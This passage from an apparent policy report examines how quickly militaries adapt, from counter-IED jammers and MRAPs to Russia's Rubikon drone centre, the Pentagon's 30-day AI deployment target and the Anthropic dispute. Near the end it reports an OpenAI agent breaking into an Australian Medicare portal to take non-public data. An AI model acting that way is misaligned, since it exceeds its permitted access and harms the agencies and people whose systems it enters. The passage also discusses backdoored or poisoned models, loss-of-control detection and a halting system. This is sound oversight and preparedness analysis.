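| 2 weeks | 75 percent | 94 percent |
| 6 weeks | 25 percent | 81 percent |
| 26 weeks | 0 percent | 19 percent |

A reform could cut a defender's delay by almost two-thirds, from 26 weeks to nine, and still provide no protection at the front if each countermeasure beats only one version. In that case, protection begins only when the delay falls below eight weeks, and each week saved below that adds 12.5 percentage points of protection. Countermeasures that beat several versions can make up for slowness. With speed alone, a defender would have to cut the delay from 26 weeks to six and a half to get 19 percent protection. Breadth also matters for the Pentagon's Gauntlets, because those drone contests are about 26 weeks apart.

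Gradual delivery adds to the delay. Suppose the first units receive the countermeasure after two weeks and the rest receive it at a steady rate over the next four. The average unit then waits four weeks, and average protection falls from 75 percent to 50 percent. A delivery period of L weeks adds L/2 weeks to the average delay, as long as the last unit gets its equipment before the enemy changes. If deliveries take 12 weeks instead of four, only half the units have the countermeasure when the enemy changes, and average protection is 19 percent.

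The model assumes that the enemy changes methods on a fixed schedule. Real enemies often change because a countermeasure has started to work, so a slow defender may face fewer changes. Suppose the enemy keeps one method until the defender beats it, then needs six weeks to find another. The share of time the defender is protected becomes 6/(6 + D), where D is the defender's delay in weeks. That share falls from 75 percent for a two-week delay to 50 percent for six weeks and 19 percent for 26, but it never reaches zero.

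The model also treats protection as all or nothing. In practice, a defender without the right countermeasure may have a partial one, as Ukraine did when it used fighters against jet-powered Shaheds. The model also counts every week equally, although some weeks of a war are much deadlier than others.

### Jammers against roadside bombs

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan allow a rough test of these ideas. The insurgents' main weapon was the improvised explosive device (IED), a homemade bomb usually hidden beside or under a road. IEDs killed more than 3,500 Americans, accounting for 60 percent of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan, according to *How the IED Won* (2017) by Shell, a US Navy bomb-disposal officer who had served in both countries.

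Many early bombs had radio triggers, so the first contest was over jamming, much like the one over drones in Ukraine. By late 2002 the US Navy had a jammer called Acorn that covered a set of frequencies with noise, and bomb makers learned to use other frequencies. The Army then made a jammer called Warlock Green from equipment designed to protect troops from artillery, and insurgents found a way around that too, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm* (2011).

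The Pentagon kept buying jammers, spending more than $3 billion on 14 types, some of which also blocked American radios (Atkinson, 2007, *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces*). It sent thousands to the two wars before it had one that a soldier on foot could carry. The total eventually passed 50,000 jammers and $17 billion, according to *The Secret History of Iraq’s Invisible War* (Shachtman, 2011).

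The later jammers worked against the bombs they were built for. Andrew Smith, an Australian brigadier, found in *Improvised Explosive Devices in Iraq, 2003-09* (2011) that radio-controlled bombs caused a much smaller proportion of American casualties by late 2007 than in mid-2006. Atkinson reported more than 3,000 IEDs in Iraq in both May and June 2007, so the Wilson Quarterly's description of IEDs as "relics" in much of the country by that summer can't be true of IEDs in general, though it may be true of radio-controlled ones.

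By then insurgents relied more on bombs that jammers could not stop. On 3 August 2005 a bomb buried deep under a road near Haditha destroyed a 26-ton armoured vehicle and killed 14 Marines. Over the next year, such attacks in western Iraq rose from a few a month to about four a day, according to *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (Atkinson, 2007). By early summer 2007 deep-buried bombs were killing more American troops in Iraq than all other roadside bombs combined. In Afghanistan, insurgents used simple bombs of wood and fertilizer that went off when someone stepped on them or drove over them, so there was no radio signal to jam.

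A jammer that covers more frequencies can keep working after the enemy changes frequency several times, but it is useless once the enemy stops using radio. The model's assumption of four versions is therefore generous for a countermeasure that works in only one way.

### The organizations that had to respond

The Pentagon noticed the problem quickly. In October 2003 General John Abizaid, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, asked for a "Manhattan-like project" against the bombs. His request led to a task force of 12 people.

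| Date | What the Pentagon set up | Size or spending |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2003 | Army IED Task Force | 12 people and $20 million |
| July 2004 | A joint team led by the Army | Congress's first dedicated funding that year was $100 million |
| June 2005 | Joint IED Defeat Task Force | Almost $1.5 billion spent by late summer |
| Early 2006 | Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) | More than $4 billion a year and about 3,000 people by 2008 |

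Roughly two and a half years passed between the first deaths and the creation of a permanent organization. Smith considers this impressive for such a large bureaucracy, but estimates that the full response, including new vehicles, training and routine budgets, took five to six years.

A small defence bureaucracy evidently doesn't guarantee a fast response if few people feel the danger. Australia's was far smaller than that of the United States, yet Australia took 28 months longer to create its own task force. It had fewer than 1,000 troops in Iraq, most of them in safer places, and it already had suitable armoured vehicles on order. Smith also credits much of the progress in both countries to new leaders, who were less attached to existing plans.

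The US Army also had a Rapid Equipping Force, which aimed to get urgently needed equipment to troops within 180 days, according to SD Québec's *US Army discontinues Rapid Equipping Force* (2020). That is almost exactly the 26-week delay in the table. A 180-day response was very fast for the Pentagon and useful for problems that lasted, but too slow to keep up with a bomb maker who could change a trigger in a few weeks.

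Investigators for the House Armed Services Committee concluded that nobody could show which of JIEDDO's programs worked, or how well (*House Questions Joint IED Success Claims*, 2008). GAO likewise found in 2009 that JIEDDO lacked reliable data on its effectiveness. This was partly a result of speed, because an office that rushes equipment to several units at once has no unequipped group to compare them with. But without reliable data, JIEDDO could go on funding weak ideas.

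The armed services were supposed to take over paying for JIEDDO's successful equipment, but JIEDDO's timetable for handing over projects did not match the Pentagon's budget cycle. DIU has the same problem with its prototypes today.

### What the wait for armoured vehicles cost

Mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs) were a broader countermeasure than jammers because their V-shaped hulls deflect a blast from below, whatever sets off the bomb. South African engineers had developed such hulls more than 20 years earlier, so the United States did not have to invent them.

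Marines in the field asked for 1,169 MRAPs in February 2005, according to *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*, Sullivan's 2009 GAO testimony to Congress. (Smith dates the request to June.) The Marine Corps decided to send armoured Humvees instead, which had flatter bottoms and gave less protection. It signed the first MRAP contract, for 144 vehicles, in November 2006, 21 months after the request. The first units were ready to use MRAPs in October 2007, about 33 months after the request.

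Production went quickly after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's top acquisition priority in May 2007. Manufacturers had built 6,935 by March 2008. By July 2009 they had built 16,204, at a cost of about $22.7 billion.

PBS's *After Delays and Criticism, Pentagon Shifts Priorities to Protect Soldiers* reported that IEDs had killed at least 1,200 Americans since the first request. A speech in the Congressional Record (2007) estimated that MRAPs would have saved 207 to 247 of the 309 Americans whom IEDs had killed so far that year, or two-thirds to four-fifths. If the same share held for all 1,200 deaths, MRAPs would have saved 800 to 960 lives.

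An earlier contract would have saved fewer people than that. Factories needed more than a year to build the first 7,000 vehicles, some victims were on foot, and insurgents would have started adapting to MRAPs sooner. Even so, a large part of the 21-month wait came from a decision that a different vehicle was good enough, and faster engineering could not have shortened that part.

### Did the countermeasures work?

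In Iraq, insurgents needed about five IED attacks to cause one casualty early in the war and about 20 later on, according to Shell, largely because armour and jammers made each bomb less dangerous. But the number of attacks fell sharply only from June 2007, because of a change in the wider war. The United States had sent more troops, and many Sunni tribesmen had begun working with them against the insurgents.

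In Afghanistan, by contrast, the number of attacks per casualty fell from 14 to 11 by 2010, which means the bombs became more effective. Coalition casualties dropped after 2012 largely because Afghan forces took over the dangerous work, and attacks on those forces rose by 124 percent that year.

*Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) examined declassified military records of 94,679 IED events in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014. About 46 percent of the insurgents' bombs went off, and troops neutralized the rest. The paper found no evidence that this share fell over the period or that the explosions became less harmful to coalition troops. Bomb makers adapted to specific defences. For instance, when vehicles began pushing rollers to set off pressure-triggered bombs early, insurgents rearranged the bombs so that the blast still reached the vehicle.

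Shell reports that troops in both wars found and cleared 40 percent of bombs in the first months and 60 percent by the end of 2011. The two accounts may differ because Trebbi and colleagues' records start in 2006, more than four years into the Afghan war, so they would miss any early gains.

American spending may have kept the bombs' success rate from rising, so a flat rate does not show that the money was wasted. In Trebbi and colleagues' model, the chance that a bomb works equals the bomb makers' capability divided by the two sides' combined capability. If the two sides are equally capable, half the bombs work. If both then double their capability, half still work, but if only the bomb makers do, two-thirds work. Each side also learns from the other's previous move, so bomb makers learn from new armour even as it stops their current bombs.

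The costs were still very unequal. Shell cites a $265 bomb that could disable a $525,000 vehicle. If insurgents needed 20 such bombs to cause one casualty, they would spend $5,300. Making them use four times as many bombs per casualty saved lives but gave them little financial reason to stop.

### A mathematical pattern in fatal attacks

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, looked for a pattern in how quickly insurgents became more dangerous. Science published a version of the work later that year. Neil Johnson, a physicist, and his co-authors used iCasualties, an independent website that recorded coalition deaths. For each province of Afghanistan and Iraq, they listed the days on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier, up to the summer of 2010. They then fitted the gaps between those days to a progress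 curve, a formula that researchers also use to describe how factories and surgical teams improve with practice:

τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the first gap in days, τₙ is the nth gap, and b measures how fast the gaps shrink. The gaps stay the same if b is zero and grow if b is negative.

In Afghan provinces where the first gap was longer, later gaps tended to shrink faster. The best fit across the provinces was b = 0.91 × log₁₀(τ₁) − 1.25, where τ₁ is the first gap in days and b measures how quickly the gaps shrink. In a province with a first gap of 100 days, b would be 0.57 and the tenth gap would be about 27 days.

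The researchers explain the curve as an arms race between insurgents and the military, which they call the Red Queen and the Blue King. The Red Queen is named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In their model, the insurgents' lead grows or shrinks by one step at each fatal day, as if by coin toss, so after n fatal days the typical lead is proportional to the square root of n. If the frequency of attacks is proportional to the lead, b is 0.5. If the military never adapted, b would be 1, and if it matched every move, b would be close to 0. Most fitted values lie around 0.5.

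This could make b a useful measure of whether a defender is keeping up, but the evidence is weak. Only about half the provinces had enough days with deaths to fit a curve. In Iraq, the pattern broke down around the time of the troop surge, and the gaps between those days generally lengthened afterward. The link between b and the first gap may also be partly a statistical artifact, because a line fitted to noisy points tends to be steeper when it starts higher, and no gap can be shorter than one day.

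In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009), which they later revised to respond to Johnson's team, Clauset and Gleditsch offered a simpler explanation, that attacks become more frequent as a group grows because more fighters carry out more attacks. A growing insurgency could produce a similar curve even if neither side changed its methods. Johnson and colleagues, whose research JIEDDO helped fund, did not compare the gaps with the dates when jammers or new vehicles arrived. Their curve therefore can't show how much a shorter response delay would have helped.

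### What happened after the wars

By 2015 the Army had made permanent both the Rapid Equipping Force and the Asymmetric Warfare Group, which advised units on new threats. *Army retains wartime rapid acquisition teams* (Serbu, 2015) reported that the leaders of both groups still considered them highly relevant. In 2020 the Army announced that it would close both by 30 September 2021 because it wanted their people and money for large-scale combat against powerful states, according to *Army to discontinue Asymmetric Warfare Group and Rapid Equipping Force* (U.S. Army, 2020).

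The closures made sense if armies needed to adapt quickly mainly when fighting insurgents. Russia invaded Ukraine less than five months after the deadline, and that war soon showed that armies also need to adapt quickly when fighting a powerful state.

JIEDDO survived in a smaller role. The Pentagon renamed it twice and then placed it under the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which mainly deals with weapons of mass destruction. Its mission changed from defeating IEDs as a strategic weapon to helping the military adapt to battlefield surprise. It still had trouble proving results. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on 95 of its projects, worth $1.6 billion, and found that the organization had continued or ended eight without a proper assessment, according to Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016).

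Fast-track offices are easy to close in peacetime because the threats they were built for have faded and no group is pushing to prepare for the next ones yet. The Pentagon has since had to create new offices for drones and counter-drone equipment, and their staff must rebuild many of the same contacts and habits.

### Russia's answer to faster Ukrainian units

Ukraine usually introduces new drone technology first, while Russia has been good at copying it and spreading it across its forces, according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026).

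In a variation on the model, a slower army can gain more from an improvement by equipping more of its units. Suppose one army fields an improvement after two weeks but can equip only 10 percent of its units. Its enemy fields a copy after ten weeks and equips 60 percent. If the improvement stays useful for 26 weeks, average coverage over that period is 9 percent for the first army and 37 percent for the copier. If it stays useful for only eight weeks, the copy arrives too late to help. With these invented numbers, the copier has higher average coverage if the improvement stays useful for more than about 12 weeks.

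Russia's main organization for spreading improvements is Rubikon, a drone centre that Defence Minister Andrei Belousov created on 2 August 2024. *Inside Rubicon* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes how the centre combines research, purchasing, training and combat under one command. Earlier Russian drone groups often relied on volunteers for funding, and their discoveries reached the rest of the army unevenly.

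Rubikon's combat detachments get drones directly from manufacturers and tell the manufacturers what needs fixing. They test new equipment and tactics at the front, then train crews from ordinary units. Other staff take apart captured equipment and develop software and jammers. The detachments usually attack Ukrainian drone crews and supply routes rather than frontline infantry.

The Rubikon centre grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, and the planned size of a standard detachment rose from 149 to 474. Its units helped Russia retake the territory Ukraine had held in Kursk. Ukrainian brigades near Kostyantynivka attributed some later Russian advances to Rubikon, saying it had kept them from supplying the infantry and drone crews who were supposed to stop the attacks. The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reported that Ukraine had effectively lost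 its advantage in drones.

Rapid growth has weakened what made Rubikon effective. It has lowered its recruiting standards and taken drone teams from ordinary regiments, leaving those regiments with fewer drones. About 600 of its members left with its former commander for a rival drone brigade that hopes to grow from 1,300 to 7,000 people. Ukraine had a similar problem when its elite drone units took many of the best pilots from its brigades.

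Rubikon also suggests that speed and scale can improve together. Its direct contact with manufacturers makes its units faster than the rest of the Russian army, and its training shortens the time before other units catch up. In the model's terms, it reduces both the delay and the delivery period.

### Does faster adaptation decide wars?

Sceptics have a good case. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found that Russia used new methods and elite drone units to narrow the gap with Ukraine in 2025, but did not achieve a decisive breakthrough. Rubikon, one of those units, sent several detachments to support the main Russian offensive around Pokrovsk. Russia took most of the city but could not exploit its deepest advance, near Dobropillia, after Ukraine moved in assault troops, special forces and drone units.

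Shell similarly argues that American innovation against IEDs saved lives but never took the initiative from the bomb makers, and that troops did better when relations with local people improved. Tollast of RUSI said in the institute's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* (2025) that small, semi-independent Ukrainian units did very well when Russia had no advanced drone operation, but that Ukraine now needed a clear, central plan of its own.

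Supporters of rapid adaptation can reply that a stalemate between two adapting armies is little evidence of what would happen if one of them stopped. Trebbi and colleagues make this point about the flat success rate of bombs in Afghanistan. The Excalibur shells that Russian jamming made useless give some indication of what happens when an army doesn't adapt. Preventing a breakthrough is also a considerable achievement for a defender.

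The evidence best supports the modest claim that armies lose people and equipment unnecessarily when they adapt too slowly. An army that adapts faster still needs enough troops, enough factories and a workable plan to win. The sceptics' examples are mostly about winning rather than avoiding losses, so they are weak grounds for accepting a long delay.

### Fast parts on slow platforms

No navy could revise its submarines every few weeks. A shipyard builds the hull around the reactor, the weapons and the crew's living space, so a change to one often means redesigning the others. A mistake can kill everyone on board. Engineers can rarely reach a satellite after launch, so they have to find hardware faults while it is still on the ground.

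These platforms can tolerate long delays because the needs they meet change slowly. If a country needs submarines that are hard to find for the next 40 years, and a new class takes 12 years to arrive, the country is protected 70 percent of the time in the model. A drone radio that took 12 years to arrive would be worthless. But some parts of a submarine, such as its radios, decoys and software for recognizing an enemy's sounds, face threats that change nearly as fast as drone jamming.

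It is sensible to let a system's parts change separately. Since the late 1990s the US Navy has regularly updated the sonar on its submarines with commercial computers and new software, while keeping the same hulls. Satellite operators can change ground software and some onboard software. Those with many small satellites can also improve the hardware in each new batch.

The MRAP program did something similar with a much simpler platform. Manufacturers delivered the vehicles without radios and other mission equipment, which the government installed in Charleston, South Carolina. A new radio therefore did not require a new contract for the whole vehicle. Jammers needed frequent reprogramming, and crews could receive new settings without waiting for new armour.

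Designers have to prepare for such changes years in advance by leaving spare space, electrical power and cooling, and by using standard connections that any supplier can build for. This adds cost and weight for equipment that doesn't exist yet. Engineers also need to test each new part with the rest of the system, and software that controls a reactor or releases a weapon still needs slow, careful checks. If a new jammer needs more power than a submarine can spare, installing it may have to wait until the next long shipyard visit.

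## How quickly the Pentagon takes in new AI models

A countermeasure against a hostile AI would probably be software, and much of it would use AI models, for example to search a network for weaknesses or recognize an intruder. A military that wants such tools needs current models on its own computers. In January 2026 the Pentagon set a target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Recorded delays range from about three months to more than a year.

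### The 30-day target

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that the military could not work with models that were "months or years old". He told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's AI work, to set up a delivery schedule with suppliers that would let it deploy the latest models within 30 days. The strategy makes a supplier's ability to keep that pace a main criterion in future purchases. The software pathway, by comparison, requires only one release a year.

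Hegseth also tried to shorten the waits that slow other programs. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Offices that refuse to share data with the AI office have seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

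One of the strategy's seven lead projects is GenAI.mil, a web portal that offers commercial chatbots to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It opened on 9 December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified material, and classified networks need their own versions of each model.

### Release dates and arrival dates

OpenAI announced on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that ChatGPT would join the portal. In June one of its officials expected that to happen in early July, but ChatGPT did not become available to users until 31 August, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, arrived the same day, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon had signed an agreement for Grok around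 the time the portal opened.

| Model or product | Starting point | Where it arrived | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Public release, March 2023 | Microsoft's top-secret government cloud, May 2024 | About 14 months |
| GPT-5.4 | Public release, March 2026 | Amazon's cloud for government users, June 2026 | About 3 months |
| Grok | Agreement with the Pentagon, December 2025 | GenAI.mil, 31 August 2026 | About 8 months |
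| ChatGPT | Announcement, 9 February 2026 | GenAI.mil, 31 August 2026 | Almost 7 months |

Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) gives a figure of 18 months for GPT-4, which must include Microsoft's work before the public release. The GPT-5.4 date comes from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* and applies to federal agencies in general, so a military office may have waited longer.

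None of these delays comes close to the 30-day target, but only the GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 figures start from a public release, as the target does. The ChatGPT and Grok figures measure how long the Pentagon took to bring a new supplier onto the portal, most of which is work it has to do only once. A fairer test would be how soon each new version of ChatGPT or Gemini replaces the old one. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on deployment speed, but they go to his deputy, not to the public.

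Suppose a supplier replaces its best model every 90 days. By the formula used earlier for jammers, troops who get each model after a 30-day delay would have the newest one two-thirds of the time. With a seven-month delay, they would never have it and would usually be two versions behind. An older model is still useful for drafting a logistics plan, but it could be a serious handicap against an attacker using a newer one.

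### From a public release to a soldier's screen

The first step is a contract, which settles the price and what the military may do with the model. A company handling classified work also needs a security clearance for its facilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, got its clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The Pentagon then needs somewhere to run the model. Sensitive documents can't go through a company's public service, so engineers build a separate environment and find enough computing power for it. A former defence official told Nextgov that this process was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could escape. Officials can accredit the system only after this kind of security review.

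Staff also have to connect the model to useful data without showing people files they are not allowed to see. A planner and a personnel clerk may have permission to read different documents, so the system has to apply each user's permissions every time it answers a question.

Training users is the last step, although it continues after launch. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, said in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) that users must learn to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. She thought having several models would help because users could compare the models' answers.

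When an existing supplier updates a model, the contract and most of the hosting are already in place. Testing is harder to skip, because a new version can behave differently from the last. The Pentagon can therefore meet the 30-day target mainly by testing each version within a few weeks or by accepting less testing.

### Having access and getting work done

The Pentagon says that by May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and had entered "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. If that means between 20 million and 90 million, the average user entered roughly one to three prompts a week. Some people surely used it every day, but many must have barely used it after trying it once.

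Restrictions on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, may discourage users. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, an unnamed official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software, use it inside an email inbox or build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The Pentagon counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal, so the official may have meant agents that can act in other programs. One person's estimate is weak evidence of a twelvefold difference, but a defensive tool would need the missing connections, because an AI that can't reach other software can suggest a fix for a vulnerable computer but can't install it.

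Most military countermeasures also fall outside GenAI.mil. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want the portal's models used in combat. Combat uses depend on classified networks, where Claude was the only model available until early 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

### How terms of use interrupted the supply of Claude

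American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, largely through the software company Palantir. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute that arose after the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil in autumn 2025. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

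Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. It also thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two could not agree.

Administration officials told Axios that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a company before or after an operation. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto. He gave the company until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

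Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave another reason in a podcast interview covered by Fortune (2026). He feared a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it gave false answers or ignored instructions.

The Pentagon then had to replace its only model on classified systems during a war with Iran. Hegseth first allowed six months, which would have ended on 27 August. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the department's chief information officer issued a 180-day order on 6 March and another in April, and the deadline slipped towards the end of September. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI products on classified networks, though it was unclear how many already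 had permission to operate there. Michael said the department had finished about 90 percent of the move by 10 September. He said that depending on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

The replacement shows that the Pentagon can change models on classified networks within about six months when its leaders insist, though this effort went into regaining a capability it already had. Retraining people who had learned to rely on Claude would take longer than removing the software, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

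### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk under the law in her case.

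By then, neither side disputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the military is running it. The government had also conceded that the technology was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before he called Anthropic a threat. The government was still discussing work with Anthropic on the company's newer Mythos model.

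On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations, and the Washington ruling is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

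On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Claude was still shut out of the Pentagon at the start of December.

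A complete victory would not necessarily bring Claude back. Lin wrote that the Pentagon can choose any AI supplier it likes, so the two sides would still have to agree on terms.

The government's case is stronger on reliability of supply than on sabotage, because the fear of a poisoned model applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic. But a military that plans operations around a model needs to know it can keep using it, as Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). Anthropic could not see or block what the Pentagon did with Claude, because its limits existed only in the contract, but it could decline to supply the next version. A department that wants a new model every few months therefore depends more on its suppliers' goodwill than one that buys a finished product.

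Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons rests on how often its own model makes mistakes, which a developer is well placed to judge. Its surveillance argument is partly about whether the law is good enough, which Congress normally decides. Congress could settle both questions by setting limits for every supplier, so the rules would stay the same if the Pentagon switched suppliers.

### The dangers of falling behind and of hurrying

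Forethought, a research organization that studies how societies could prepare for advanced AI, sees slow government adoption as a danger in itself. Its 2025 paper *The AI Adoption Gap*, by Lizka Vaintrob, argues that if companies use advanced AI throughout their work and the government does not, officials may be unable to understand or respond to problems that develop at the speed of AI. They may also come to depend on the companies they are supposed to oversee. A government that has put off adoption could then have to adopt AI all at once during a crisis, with little experience of where it fails.

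The Anthropic dispute supports part of this argument. The Pentagon had only one model on its classified networks, so a quarrel with one company became an urgent problem. Working with several suppliers earlier would have given the Pentagon more choice and more practice.

Adopting new models quickly also carries risks. Both sides in the California case accepted that models can act against the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they work with little supervision. Someone might also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. Testers have no dependable way to detect such tampering, and a 30-day limit gives them less time to look, while cuts to the Pentagon's test office leave fewer people to do the work. In a conflict with a rogue AI, a compromised model with access to defensive systems could do more harm than an outdated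 one.

Vaintrob recognizes these risks, and favours steps that make adoption easier and safer, such as hiring more technical staff. Her argument also allows for a gradual rollout. The Pentagon could give new models to a small team of network defenders within days, on isolated computers, and wait for fuller tests before connecting the models to important systems. The team would learn what the models can do, which would help it predict what an attacker could do with them. Hegseth's strategy allows such experiments, but its main measures reward speed and use, and it sets no comparable target for finding faults.

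### Congress's steering committee

Congress tried to make the Pentagon look further ahead. The defence act for fiscal 2026 required the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast how AI more advanced than anything now in use may develop, assess what rival countries are doing, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt and control such systems. Its remit includes artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most mental work.

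Little of the committee's work has become public. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, ten months after the deadline for creating the committee. A supplier that replaces its best model every 90 days would do so three times in that period. The Deputy Secretary, who helps lead the committee's work on risk, also receives the monthly reports on how fast the Pentagon is deploying AI.

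## Whether defenders could match the pace of a rogue AI

People can already stop an AI system in under a minute if it runs on computers they control, and they can fix many software flaws within weeks. In the incidents of 2026, however, they took months to notice what an AI had done, tell the right officials and agree on a lasting response, and physical defences would take even longer.

Suppose a rogue AI is breaking into water companies' computers and finds a new way in whenever a company blocks it. The defenders' response has five stages.

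| Stage | What defenders have to do |
|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that something is interfering with the pumps |
| Attribution | Work out that an AI is responsible, and whether a person or government is directing it |
| Decision | Agree on a response and find someone with the authority to order it |
| Building | Write a software fix, or make equipment such as manual controls |
| Deployment | Install the fix at every water company |

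The evidence on these stages is indirect, because none of the 2026 incidents described here involved an AI that kept changing its methods while defenders tried to stop it.

### Three months from breach to prime minister

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked a data portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health scheme. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

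| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |

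OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs, so most of the first 54 days were lost to slow detection. It then took another 29 days to tell the victim, Services Australia, a delay that better monitoring would not have shortened. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed the break-in on its own. Once its staff read the email, they needed only four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw, and they began strengthening the portal while still investigating.

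OpenAI later reported a much faster way to stop its own models. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes somebody to notice a problem and decide to act. By the time OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, there was probably nothing left to halt. The system also covers only OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so it could not stop a copy of a model running on stolen machines.

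Detecting a loss of control over an AI depends heavily on the companies that build the models. A study by RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US government, found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few checks by outsiders (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). A model may behave differently in a test than in real use. People can also modify open-source models and run them where no developer is watching.

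### Why attribution divided RAND's players

RAND explored attribution and decision-making in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months from spring 2025 with different players each time. The players spent two hours acting as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis.

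In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, similar reports are coming in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread worldwide and are taking over factories.

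The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker could rule out the right response.

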